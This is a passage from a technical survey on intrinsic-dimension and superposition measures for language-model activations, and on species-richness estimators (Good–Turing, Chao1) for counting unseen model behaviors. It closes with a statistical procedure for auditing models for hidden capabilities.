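The cube result is less impressive than it looks, because Facco and colleagues joined the cube's opposite faces so that it had no edges. Schulte and Rügamer kept the edges when they drew 5,000 points from balls of increasing dimension, 20 times for each. Both TwoNN and the maximum likelihood estimator underestimated the dimension by more as it rose, and changing the number of neighbors didn't remove the bias. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a larger surrounding space made little difference to the estimates, so the error comes from the true dimension, not the layer's width.

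*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) describes a theorem that, for smooth shapes of limited curvature, the best possible estimator's chance of getting the dimension wrong falls exponentially with the number of points, even in the worst case. The theorem concerns what happens as samples grow, so it gives little assurance about an estimate from 5,000 activations.

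### About 20 dimensions out of thousands

Published estimates of intrinsic dimension in language models are very low compared with the width of the layers. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, examined 28 models on multiple-choice questions and simple reasoning tasks. Most estimates were between 5 and 37, in layers with 768 to 4,096 dimensions. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found peak TwoNN estimates of 19.2 to 22.1 in six models and maximum likelihood estimates of 23.1 to 29.8. The estimates hardly differed between models, although the widest model was 2.7 times as wide as the narrowest.

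Estimates usually rise through the early layers, peak around the middle and then fall. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports a middle peak in every model tested on passages from Wikipedia, and a second peak near the end in some. The shape also depends on where in each layer researchers measure. Joshi and colleagues found a clear hump in the output of the MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, but a more gradual change in the running total that passes from layer to layer.

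Many papers interpret the middle peak as a phase of abstraction, in which the model combines words into more general information about meaning and syntax. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) named this phase. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) builds on the idea to explain why activations from some layers predict human brain activity better than others. Joshi and colleagues connect the peak with decisions instead. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of answers read directly from intermediate layers jumped just after the peak, though they stress that this is only a correlation. The dimension of the last layer also no longer correlated with accuracy once they excluded models that did no better than the baseline.

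All these interpretations assume that the estimates reflect the model rather than the particular texts used to measure it.

### Local and global regimes

That assumption fails in a comparison of nouns and prepositions. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) estimated the dimension of the last token's activations for 10,000 passages ending in a noun and 10,000 ending in a preposition. Nouns had the higher dimension in nearly every layer, but they included more than 2,600 different words and the prepositions only about 43. When both groups had 25 words with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

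To find out why, Osman and colleagues built sets of 10,000 passages each, varying the number of different final nouns from 1 to 10,000. They used Gride, with $k$ now denoting the rank of the farther of the two neighbors. Activations for the same word in different contexts tend to lie close together. If each word appears in $m$ passages and $k$ is smaller than $m$, all $k$ neighbors can belong to the same word. In this case, which they call the local regime, the estimate describes how context changes the representation of a single word. In the global regime, where $k$ is much larger than $m$, most neighbors must belong to other words, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged.

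With $N$ passages and $n$ words, $m=N/n$, so the change should begin at

$$n=\frac{N}{k}$$

For $k=128$ that is about 78 nouns, and for $k=16$ it is 625. The formula has no free parameters, and it predicted the transition at all six scales tested on the main model and in seven other models. The maximum likelihood estimator gave the same pattern. Sets with fewer nouns had higher estimates in the local regime, but in the global regime the estimates rose with the number of nouns and then leveled off.

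The same would happen in the layer with 20 languages and 5 topics if its activations had a little noise. With 10,000 texts, each of the 100 combinations would have 100 noisy copies. An estimate from fewer than 100 neighbors would give the dimension of the noise, while an estimate from several hundred would depend on how the 100 combinations are arranged. Neither estimate would be 0, the dimension of the layer without noise.

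The middle peak appears in both regimes, which is good evidence that it isn't caused by the particular word list. A sharp second peak in the last layers appears only near the transition, and Osman and colleagues regard it as an artifact. The second peaks in other studies could have the same cause.

### Can the dimension rise from layer to layer?

Schulte and Rügamer make a more fundamental objection, that the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next. A function is Lipschitz if it never stretches the distance between two points by more than some constant factor $L$. If a Lipschitz layer maps $x$ to $y$, every activation within $r$ of $x$ ends up within $Lr$ of $y$, so the ball of radius $Lr$ around $y$ contains at least as much probability as the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. In the limit as $r$ shrinks, $L$ doesn't affect how fast the probability falls, so it can't fall faster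 around $y$ than around $x$. The dimension at $y$ is therefore no higher than at $x$. For example, a Lipschitz function can't turn a line into a surface.

Most parts of a neural network are Lipschitz, including linear maps, ReLUs and the usual normalization steps. Attention isn't Lipschitz in general, but it is when its inputs stay within a bounded region. So the true dimension should stay level or fall from layer to layer, but the estimates rise in the early layers. A constant bias can't explain the difference, because estimates that were always, say, a third of the true value would still fall when the true value fell. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates don't indicate the true dimension even in relative terms.

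This argument is strongest for image networks, where the estimates come from entire layers and rose even within a single class of image. It is weaker for language models, because the theorem compares one whole layer with the next, while researchers usually measure only the last token's activation. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the last one, so the dimension of the last token's activations could rise without contradicting the theorem. For example, if all prompts end in the same word, these activations may start out almost identical across prompts and then spread out as the context comes in.

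For language models, Schulte and Rügamer give another argument that doesn't depend on this. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many prompts, and each one produces a single activation at a given layer and position. A countable set of points has dimension zero. The true dimension is therefore zero in every layer of every language model, so a profile that rises to 20 can't be measuring it.

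The proof is correct, but it concerns a limit that no estimator reaches. Any sample of 10,000 activations is a finite set too, whether it comes from text or from a smooth surface. The estimators measure how the points are spaced at distances where there are neighbors to compare, and at those distances text activations may well look like a continuous cloud. The proof does rule out one true number that the estimates would converge on as the sample grows. An estimate of 20 therefore needs to be reported with its sample size and scale, as did the estimate for the plane with added noise.

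### The spread of variance

If the estimates don't follow the true dimension, something else must make the profiles so similar across models. Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause in three models with about 7 to 8 billion weights, using 10,000 prompts. Layer width was constant, so it couldn't explain the similarity, and the average cosine similarity between prompts hardly changed from layer to layer. But the activation vectors grew longer and moved apart, and in the early layers the distances to near and far neighbors grew by similar amounts.

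It matters that the distances grow by similar amounts because the estimators use ratios of distances. If a point's two nearest neighbors are at distances 1 and 1.1, TwoNN gives a dimension of 10.5. Adding 1 to both distances raises the estimate to 20.5, whereas doubling both leaves it at 10.5. Longer activations therefore raise the estimate only if the shape of the cloud also changes.

Of the statistics compared, the spectral entropy matched the profiles best. If the activations have variances $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ along their principal components, each component has a share $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ of the total. The spectral entropy, which Schulte and Rügamer call the von Neumann entropy, is the Shannon entropy of these shares. It rose and fell across the layers much as the Gride estimates did, and the same resemblance appeared in several image networks. Schulte and Rügamer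 therefore suggest that the estimates reflect how widely the variance is spread over linear directions.

The exponential of the spectral entropy is an effective number of directions. The participation ratio is the Hill number of order 2 for the same shares:

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Both equal $m$ if the variance is evenly divided among $m$ directions. Another version, the effective rank, uses the entropy of the singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. These are the values for the language-and-topic layer when all combinations are equally common. Each of its 19 language directions has a variance of 0.05, and each of its 4 topic directions has a variance of 0.2.

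| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Linear dimensions | 23 |
| Effective rank | 22.0 |
| Exponential of spectral entropy | 18.6 |
| Participation ratio | 14.8 |

The participation ratio also suggests why neighbor-based estimates might follow the spread of variance. For normally distributed activations, the variance of the squared distance between two random points, divided by its squared mean, is $2/\text{PR}$. When the participation ratio is low, distances vary a lot, so the second neighbor is noticeably farther away than the first and the estimated dimension is low. When the ratio is high, all distances are nearly equal and the estimate is high. This explanation is plausible but not established, because real activations aren't normally distributed and the evidence from language models is that the curves look similar.

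The estimates are still useful as descriptive statistics. The middle peak appears in separately trained models and with several estimators, so it must reflect a real change in how activations are arranged. The estimates are safest for comparing layers of one model on the same prompts. Comparing data sets requires the same number of samples and neighbors, and similar numbers of distinct words. The spectral entropy takes little extra work to compute alongside these estimates and is easier to interpret.

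*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) points out a further problem with comparing different models. A statistic may change when the coordinates of a hidden layer change, even if the network computes the same function. For example, four uncorrelated ReLU neurons with equal variance have a participation ratio of 4. Multiplying one neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't affect the network's output, but the participation ratio drops to 1.06. The true dimension would stay the same, but nobody can estimate it well.

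### Effective features from SAE activations

Statistics based on variances can never exceed the width of the layer, so they can't detect superposition. Bereska and colleagues avoid this limit by using an SAE. If $z_{i,s}$ is the strength of latent $i$ on sample $s$, the latent's share of all activity is

$$p_i=\frac{\sum_s|z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j\sum_s|z_{j,s}|}$$

The number of effective features, $F$, is the exponential of the entropy of these shares. Bereska and colleagues divide $F$ by the number of neurons $N$ and define superposition as a ratio above 1.

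In the language-and-topic layer, $F$ depends on the dictionary. With 25 latents, one for each language and one for each topic, each language has a share of 0.025 and each topic a share of 0.1, which gives $F=20$. With 100 latents, one for each language-topic pair, $F=100$.

Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference. The example contradicts a literal reading, since the layer's variation takes up 23 dimensions and couldn't fit into 20 neurons without overlap. The entropy measures how hard it is to guess which latent a unit of activity belongs to, not how many latents have to be readable at the same time.

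#### Checks on small networks

Bereska and colleagues also tested whether $F$ levels off as the dictionary grows. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks, where the network must tell whether the number of ones among four bits is odd. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the layer's width. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, $F$ reached a plateau. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept growing, and with a penalty of 10 the SAE suppressed the features entirely. The plateau is encouraging, but someone studying a real model wouldn't know which penalty to trust.

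Another check used Tracr, which converts a program into transformer weights. The program for reversing a short sequence had 45 dimensions, but $F$ was only 12. For sorting, $F$ was 10. When the researchers compressed the networks into fewer and fewer neurons, $F$ fell with the number of neurons and never clearly exceeded it, and the networks began to fail. Features in these tasks are active on most inputs, so theory predicts little superposition, and $F$ correctly indicated little.

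#### Main findings

Dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons, reduced the effective number of features $F$ by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks trained this way store each feature in several neurons, so that it survives when some are switched off, and this leaves room for fewer features. In a network learning modular addition, $F$ dropped sharply just as the network stopped memorizing examples and began to solve new ones.

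They also tested Elhage and colleagues' idea that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. If so, training on such examples should reduce superposition. It did on harder tasks and in small networks, where $F$ fell by up to 60%. But on simple tasks and in wide networks $F$ rose, sometimes doubling, so superposition can't be the whole explanation for the vulnerability. These comparisons assume that an SAE fits adversarially trained networks as well as ordinary ones, which is uncertain.

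The only language model in the study was Pythia-70M, a small model with 512 dimensions per layer. In one of its early MLP blocks, 21,000 of the SAE's 32,768 latents were active at least once. The paper gives the effective number for this block as 5,600 in one place and about 10,000 in another. Both are well above 512, which indicates a lot of superposition, but the discrepancy is a good reason not to quote the measure as a count. Bereska and colleagues compare the profile of $F$ across layers to the hump in intrinsic dimension. The resemblance is loose, because $F$ peaks early, falls and then rises again before the end.

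### Neither number counts kinds

A set of activations can have any number of clusters, whatever its dimension. A million separate clusters can lie along a single line, and a round cloud in 1,000 dimensions is one cluster.

Intrinsic dimension puts no limit on the number of features either. Suppose a layer stores a million features, 20 of them are active on each token, and their strengths vary independently. Near any one activation, only those 20 strengths can change gradually, so the intrinsic dimension is 20. It would also be 20 if the layer stored only a thousand features. At best, then, the dimension corresponds to L0, the number of features active at once. But the published numbers don't match very well. Estimates of intrinsic dimension for language models are around 20, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests pointed to an L0 of about 200 in two models of similar size. The dimension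 estimates may be too low, the strengths may not vary independently, or many latents may not be separate features.

The dimension can also be larger than the number of features, because a single curved feature, like the spheres in the work on tiling, may need several coordinates.

Effective numbers have a different weakness. Rare kinds barely affect them, as the example with 101 modes showed. Suppose the language-and-topic layer gains a feature, perpendicular to the rest and with a strength of 1, that is active on one text in 10,000. The number of linear dimensions rises from 23 to 24, but the exponential of the spectral entropy rises only from 18.57 to 18.58, the participation ratio from 14.759 to 14.761, and $F$, with a perfect SAE of 26 latents, from 20 to 20.008. In practice, these last three changes would be smaller than the differences between two random samples of texts. A sample of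 10,000 texts also has a 37% chance of not containing the new feature, in which case none of these numbers would change.

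## Estimating what has not yet appeared in samples

A sample contains some evidence about how much it missed. If many kinds of item appeared only once or twice, others just as rare probably didn't appear at all. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate how many species they have overlooked, and it works the same way for a language model's outputs. The analyst treats each response as an independent draw from a population of kinds, each with a fixed but unknown probability.

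The estimators need only the number of responses ($n$), the number of kinds seen ($c$), and the number of kinds seen exactly $j$ times ($f_j$). For example, if 1,000 responses from a model show 40 different behaviors, 12 of them once and 6 of them twice, then $n = 1000$, $c = 40$, $f_1 = 12$ and $f_2 = 6$.

### The chance that the next response is new

I. J. Good published the standard estimate of the missing mass (the probability that the next response is of a new kind) in 1953, reporting on wartime work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. It is the number of kinds seen once (singletons) divided by the number of responses:

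$$\hat M_0=\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{12}{1000}=1.2\%$$

The share of responses whose behavior appears only once in a sample estimates the probability that the next response will show a new behavior. If 1,001 responses are in random order, the last one shows a new behavior exactly when that behavior appears only once among all 1,001. Any response is equally likely to come last, so the probability equals the expected share of such responses among the 1,001. The analyst has only 1,000 responses and uses the share among those, which makes the estimate slightly too high on average.

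Lee and Böhme (2024) derive the exact correction in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*. Its largest term is $f_2$ divided by the number of pairs of responses, which here lowers the estimate by about 0.001 percentage points. The number of kinds seen twice therefore has little effect on the estimate of the missing mass, although it greatly affects the estimate of how many kinds are missing.

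Chance causes more error than bias does. A rough calculation gives a standard error of $\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}/n$, or half a percentage point. A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is much weaker. With 1,000 samples, the formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a margin of 16 percentage points at 95% confidence. The estimate is typically far more accurate. In simulations in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), it closely followed the true missing mass both when all kinds were equally common and when their frequencies fell steeply.

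### How many behaviors are missing?

A missing mass of 1.2% could belong to one behavior or to a thousand. The coverage-based estimator starts from the coverage, the share of probability that belongs to kinds already seen. This is about $1-f_1/n$, or 98.8%. If 40 behaviors account for 98.8% of the probability, then all of it should correspond to

$$\frac{c}{1-f_1/n}=\frac{40}{0.988}\approx 40.5$$

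behaviors. The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a much higher number:

$$c+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=40+\frac{144}{12}=52$$

Chao1 comes from comparing the chances of seeing a rare kind zero, one or two times. If a kind appears $\lambda$ times on average in a sample of this size, those chances are about $e^{-\lambda}$, $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ and $\lambda^2e^{-\lambda}/2$. The square of the second is twice the product of the other two. If all the rare kinds have the same $\lambda$, then $f_1^2=2f_0f_2$ on average, where $f_0$ is the number of unseen kinds, so Chao1 estimates $f_0$ as $f_1^2/(2f_2)$. If $\lambda$ varies between kinds, $f_1^2$ is smaller than $2f_0f_2$, so the estimate is a lower bound on average. When no kind appears exactly twice, the formula would divide by zero, and *CONSIGN* (2025) gives the usual substitute, $f_1(f_1-1)/(2(f_2+1))$. For the 40 behaviors,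 this version gives a total of 49.4.

The two totals differ because the estimators make different assumptions about how common unseen behaviors are. The coverage estimator assumes that they are as common as the average seen behavior, at about 2.5% each, so a combined probability of 1.2% amounts to only half a behavior. *Getting It All from the Crowd* (2012) notes that this version is meant for equally common kinds and that an uneven distribution requires a correction. Chao1 assumes that unseen behaviors resemble the rare ones. Twice as many behaviors appeared once as appeared twice, which suggests a probability of about 0.1% for each unseen behavior, so 1.2% amounts to 12 of them. Chao1's assumption is more sensible, since a behavior with a probability of 2.5% would almost never be absent from 1,000 responses. But the 1.2% could also consist of 1,200 behaviors at 0.001% each, and neither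 formula would reveal this.

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example of how far an estimate of the number of unseen meanings can fall short. A language model answered a question about oil producers 15 times, and its answers had six distinct meanings, of which three appeared once and two appeared twice. For illustration, they assumed that another 21 meanings existed, each with a probability of 1%. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass was 20%, close to the assumed 21%, but the Chao1 estimate of the number of unseen meanings was 2.25 instead of the assumed 21.

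### Predicting what a larger sample would show

A more modest goal is to predict how many new kinds would appear in a larger sample. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, tell how this question arose in the 1940s. The naturalist Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and Toulmin later gave the answer as an alternating sum, $118-74+44-24+\dots=75$. If the new sample is $t$ times as large as the old one, the formula is

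$$\hat U(t)=t f_1-t^2f_2+t^3f_3-\dots$$

The estimator works well for $t$ up to 1. For larger $t$, the terms with high powers of $t$ can dominate the estimate. At $t=3$, a single species caught ten times would lower the estimate by $3^{10} = 59{,}049$.

The smoothed version, which KnowSum's developers call smoothed Good–Turing and Orlitsky and colleagues call smoothed Good–Toulmin, shrinks each term and drops all terms after the $k$th:

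$$\hat U(t)=-\sum_{s=1}^{k}(-t)^s\,P\!\left(\text{Bin}\left(k,\tfrac{1}{t+1}\right)\ge s\right)f_s$$

The factor $P$ is the probability of at least $s$ successes in $k$ trials that each succeed with probability $1/(t+1)$. Orlitsky and colleagues interpret the formula as cutting off the original sum at a random point and averaging the results over the possible cutoffs. The errors from different cutoffs have opposite signs and largely cancel.

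Only $f_1$ and $f_2$ are given for the 40 behaviors, so the table uses $k=2$.

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Probability that the next response is new | 1.2% |
| Total behaviors, coverage-based | 40.5 |
| Total behaviors, Chao1 | 52 |
| New behaviors in 1,000 more responses | 7.5 |
| New behaviors in 3,000 more responses | 12.4 |
| New behaviors in 100,000 more responses | 17.8 |

### How many theorems does a language model know?

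In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) built KnowSum, a procedure based on the smoothed estimator. It collects many answers, discards false ones, merges different names for the same thing, counts how often each item appeared, and extrapolates from these counts.

For theorems, they asked each of nine language models 30,000 times for a list of 20 names, including less common ones. An answer counted if Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki had a page for it, and two names counted as the same theorem if they led to the same page. Under the stricter of two rules, the page name also had to contain the word "theorem". They then estimated how many theorems would appear after 100 times as many further answers. These are some of the results under the stricter rule:

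| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion weights | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

ChatGPT-3.5 listed more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4o has the higher estimated total. Li and colleagues consider this order more plausible because ChatGPT-4o was trained on more text. The rest of the table is harder to accept as a measure of knowledge, since it implies that a small Llama model knows more than six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The totals are better read as estimates of how varied the models' lists are, because a model can explain a theorem when asked about it by name and still never list it.

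Li and colleagues applied the same procedure to diseases, biomedical literature searches and open-ended answers. For the open-ended answers, they asked each model 1,000 times to describe an application of language models and 1,000 times to invent a dream job for one. Most models had given about 23% of their estimated total of different answers, which Li and colleagues take as a common tendency among language models. Much of this similarity may come from the formula. With the settings they used for every model, $k=6$ and $t=100$, the formula gives a share of 15% for any model whose answers are all different. Models whose answers repeat to a similar degree will get similar shares, however many answers they could really give.

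### Extrapolating by a factor of 100

Orlitsky and colleagues studied how far ahead any estimator can predict. They measure the squared error relative to the largest possible number of new kinds, $nt$, for whichever distribution is hardest to predict. On this scale, always guessing $nt/2$ has an error of at most 0.25. For the version of the estimator that KnowSum uses, with $k$ chosen as they recommend, the error is at most about

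$$n^{-\log_2(1+1/t)}$$

up to a constant factor. They also prove that no estimator can do fundamentally better. As samples grow, the worst-case error can shrink to zero only if $t$ grows more slowly than the logarithm of the sample size.

For 600,000 answers, the natural logarithm is about 13.3. The bound is roughly 0.004 at $t=3$. It rises to roughly 0.24 at $t=13$, which is already no better than a blind guess, and to 0.83 at $t=100$, which offers no assurance.

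The worst case includes distributions with hundreds of thousands of very rare kinds, so the bound doesn't prove that the theorem estimates are wrong. For the same reason, it doesn't support them at smaller factors either, since even at $t=3$ it would allow a typical error of more than 100,000 theorems. Support for the estimates has to come from tests with real data.

Li and colleagues ran such a test. They shuffled the answers, treated a half, a third or a quarter of them as the sample, and predicted how many new theorems the remainder would contain. Over 100 shuffles, the predictions closely matched the true numbers for all the models tested. Orlitsky and colleagues accurately estimated the number of distinct words in *Hamlet* (4,804 among 31,999 words) from a random fifth of the text. However, these tests cover only factors of 1 to 4, while the published totals use a factor of 100.

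Li and colleagues chose 100 partly because the estimates stopped rising at around $t=80$. The formula produces a plateau for any data, because its weights approach constants as $t$ grows with $k$ fixed, so the plateau isn't evidence that no theorems were left to find. For the 40 behaviors with $k=2$, the weights approach 2 and −1, so the estimate can never exceed $2\times12-6=18$ new behaviors, even if the model has thousands.

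The estimates at $t=100$ are also extremely sensitive to small changes in the counts. With the $k=8$ that Li and colleagues used for ChatGPT-4o, each theorem seen three times adds about 52 to the estimate, and each seen four times subtracts about 65. If four theorems had appeared four times instead of three, the estimated number of unseen theorems would have dropped from 487 to about 17. Chance could easily produce such a change. An estimate for a further sample three times the size of the original would be much easier to defend, and anyone could check it by collecting those answers.

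### Counting meanings from ten answers

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, work with much smaller samples. They ask a model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. The semantic alphabet size is the total number of meanings the model's answers to that question could have. A large alphabet suggests that the model is unsure, which may mean its answer is wrong.

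With only ten answers, the coverage-based estimator has two weaknesses. It is undefined when all the answers differ, and it adds nothing to the observed count when there are no singletons. A hybrid estimator therefore combines it with a spectral estimate, which builds a graph of how strongly the answers imply one another and computes a soft count of groups from the graph's eigenvalues. The hybrid takes the larger of the two estimates, or the spectral one alone if all the answers differ.

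Nobody knows the true alphabet size for a real model, so McCabe and colleagues tested the estimator indirectly. First, they used it to correct the entropy of the ten answers for unseen meanings and compared the result with the entropy of 100 answers, calculated with the model's own probabilities. The hybrid correction had the smallest error in all 20 combinations of five models and four question sets. For Gemma 3 on biomedical questions, for example, it reduced the mean squared error from 1.79 to 0.69. Second, they used the estimates to flag incorrect answers. Two alphabet-size estimators, including the hybrid, did as well as or better than nearly all competing methods that need only the model's text.

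These tests show that the estimates are useful, but not that the number of meanings is right. Rare meanings barely affect entropy, so an estimator could miss hundreds of them and still correct the entropy well. Flagging errors requires only that uncertain models get higher numbers than confident ones.

With ten answers, the coverage estimate can't exceed 45, which it reaches when eight meanings appear once and one appears twice ($9\times10/2=45$). If all ten answers differ, the evidence of unseen meanings is even stronger, but the hybrid switches to the spectral estimate and can't exceed 10. One of the four question sets includes questions with up to 722 acceptable kinds of answer.

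### The birthday-paradox test

An earlier method for generative models uses repeated outputs instead of singletons. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. A repeat becomes likely once the number of draws is around the square root of the number of equally likely possibilities. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, applied this to generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading image generators. They generated a batch of $s$ images, used software to flag the most similar pairs, and checked those by eye. If batches of size $s$ often contained a duplicate, they concluded that the network could make about $s^2$ distinct images.

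*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) reports that, for two networks trained on celebrity photographs, batches of about 400 generated faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. Squaring the batch size gives a rough estimate of 160,000 distinct faces. If all faces were equally common, a 50% chance of a duplicate in a batch of 400 would correspond to about 115,000.

The test can badly underestimate the number of images when some are much more common than others. Arora and Zhang give the example of a generator that produces one image 10% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among a huge number of others. Twenty samples would probably contain a duplicate, which would suggest only 400 images. Two random outputs match with probability $\sum_s p_s^2$, and the test estimates one divided by this sum, which is the Hill number of order 2. This is an effective number rather than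 richness, and for this generator it is at most 100. Arora and Zhang reply that such an uneven generator would be a failure in its own right. That is a fair answer for image generators, but it doesn't help someone looking for rare behaviors, because nearly all the repeats come from common ones.

### False singletons

All the singleton-based estimates assume that the analyst has sorted the responses correctly, and small sorting errors can change the estimates a lot. Suppose that in the sample with 40 behaviors, the clustering step wrongly counts 12 unusually worded responses as 12 separate new behaviors, an error rate of 1.2%. There are now 52 apparent behaviors, 24 of them singletons, so the estimated missing mass doubles to 2.4% and Chao1 rises from 52 to $52+576/12=100$. The coverage estimate rises only to 53.3, but that includes the 12 behaviors that don't exist.

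Merging too much has the opposite effect. If the clustering step merges six of the 12 real singletons into common behaviors, Chao1 drops from 52 to 37, below the number of behaviors actually present in the sample.

Microbiologists know this problem well, because errors in reading DNA produce sequences that look like rare species. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* notes that one popular program handles these errors by deleting all singletons, while another keeps them. After the deletion, Chao1's estimate of the number of unseen species is always zero.

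Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, offer a better solution. They ignore the observed number of singletons and estimate the true number from the kinds seen two, three and four times. *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (2016) also treats the number of singletons as unknown, mainly to check whether a richness estimate holds without that number. An analyst of model outputs could run the same check. But the check needs enough kinds seen two to four times, and *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* reports that the Chiu–Chao correction occasionally gave negative numbers on sparse data. The check may also work less well for text, because a model can easily repeat an odd phrasing, which would create false kinds that appear twice.

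When there are only a few dozen singletons, the simplest way to guard against false items is to read them all. KnowSum's automatic verification step should have caught such items, but it accepted "List of Theorems", presumably because a page with that name exists. With 574 appearances, this was among the most frequent accepted answers from one model.

### Samples that are not independent

Separate responses to the same prompt are independent if nothing carries over from one to the next, but items on the same list are not, because a model that has just written "Pythagorean theorem" is unlikely to write it again. ChatGPT-4o named that theorem 29,848 times in 30,000 lists, so it must have been on nearly every list. If the 20 items on each list had been independent draws with the same overall frequency, the theorem would have been missing from about a third of the lists.

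When responses contain several items, the natural sampling unit is the list. *STADS* (2018), which applies these methods to software testing, recommends the Chao2 estimator for such data. Its formula is nearly the same as Chao1's, but it counts the lists that contain an item rather than the item's total appearances. Treating each list as one sample would reduce KnowSum's sample size from 600,000 answers to 30,000 lists and its natural logarithm from 13.3 to 10.3, which would make a factor of 100 even harder to justify.

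Running the same prompts repeatedly can hide unseen behaviors. Suppose someone collects 1,000 responses by running 100 prompts ten times each, and 20 of the prompts each trigger a behavior on every run that no other prompt triggers. Each of those behaviors appears ten times, so there may be no singletons, in which case the Good–Turing estimate is zero. That is correct for more runs of the same 100 prompts. To estimate the chance that a new prompt triggers a new behavior, the analyst has to count prompts instead of responses. Each of the 20 behaviors appeared on only one prompt, so a new prompt of the same sort has about a 20% chance of triggering another one.

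Pooling data from different contexts can cause errors too. *Forking* (2026) pooled the words that followed many passages and used singletons to estimate how often the next word would be new. The estimates closely tracked how novelty changed as passages became more common, but they were too low overall.

### Dependence on the prompt

Even with perfect sorting and independent samples, the estimates apply only to the prompts and settings that produced the sample. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions and longer lists increased both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. A higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable, had the same effect. So did turning off nucleus sampling, a setting that excludes the least likely words and can make some theorems impossible to produce. Because the estimated total changes with these choices, it doesn't measure everything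 a model has learned.

The missing mass can be close to zero for one set of prompts even when the model has many behaviors that appear only on other prompts. The model in the earlier example refuses to discuss one topic in one language. If that language is not English, a million English responses would not include the refusal, and no formula based on $f_1$ and $f_2$ could indicate that it exists.

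Using several sources of prompts helps somewhat. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) searched for short instructions that improve a model's performance on a task. They took candidates from the web, a language model's suggestions and a prompt optimizer, then used the corrected version of Chao1 to estimate how many they had missed. They state that the result applies only to those sources. It estimates what the same search would still find if it continued, and excludes any instruction that none of the three sources could produce.

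## Using the estimates in an audit for hidden capabilities

An audit of a language model is a search for behaviors that its developers or users would want to know about before relying on it. Auditors can use the rate at which new behaviors appear to decide when to stop looking, and an estimate of the total to judge how much they may have missed. Comparing counts for two versions of a model can show whether the new version does something the old one did not. All of these uses require counts of behaviors, so counts of clusters or features help only by suggesting where to look.

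### A procedure

1. Decide what counts as one behavior before reading any responses. Agreeing with a false claim and praising a bad essay could be two behaviors or one tendency to please the user.
2. Fix the inputs, including the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), the tools available to the model and the sampling settings.
3. Collect responses under several kinds of elicitation, which are ways of getting a model to show what it can do. Examples are ordinary questions, long conversations and prefilling, where the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. Keep a separate record for each kind.
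4. Count the behaviors, reading the rare ones by hand to catch sorting errors.
5. Estimate the remainder. The missing mass and Chao1 work within one kind of elicitation, and the overlap between two kinds gives another estimate.
6. Plant known behaviors in copies of the model and have auditors examine these copies without knowing what they contain. Include unmodified copies to measure false alarms.
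7. Report the counts together with the unit, the inputs and the share of planted behaviors that the auditors found.

An auditor comparing two versions of a model needs to use the same inputs and settings for both, and even then chance can produce a difference. Suppose a behavior appears in three of 1,000 responses from the new version and in none of 1,000 from the old one. If both versions had the same rate, there would be a 1 in 8 chance that all three appearances came from the new version. With five appearances the chance falls to 1 in 32, but an auditor who checks 40 such behaviors should still expect about one false alarm.

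### Two auditors and their overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish from one catch, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation works for two auditors. Suppose one finds 12 behaviors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first auditor's behaviors. If the second auditor also found half of all the behaviors there are, the total is 20. With $a$ and $b$ behaviors on the two lists and $m$ on both, the estimate is

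$$\hat N=\frac{ab}{m}=\frac{12\times10}{6}=20$$

The two lists contain 16 different behaviors, so about four are missing.

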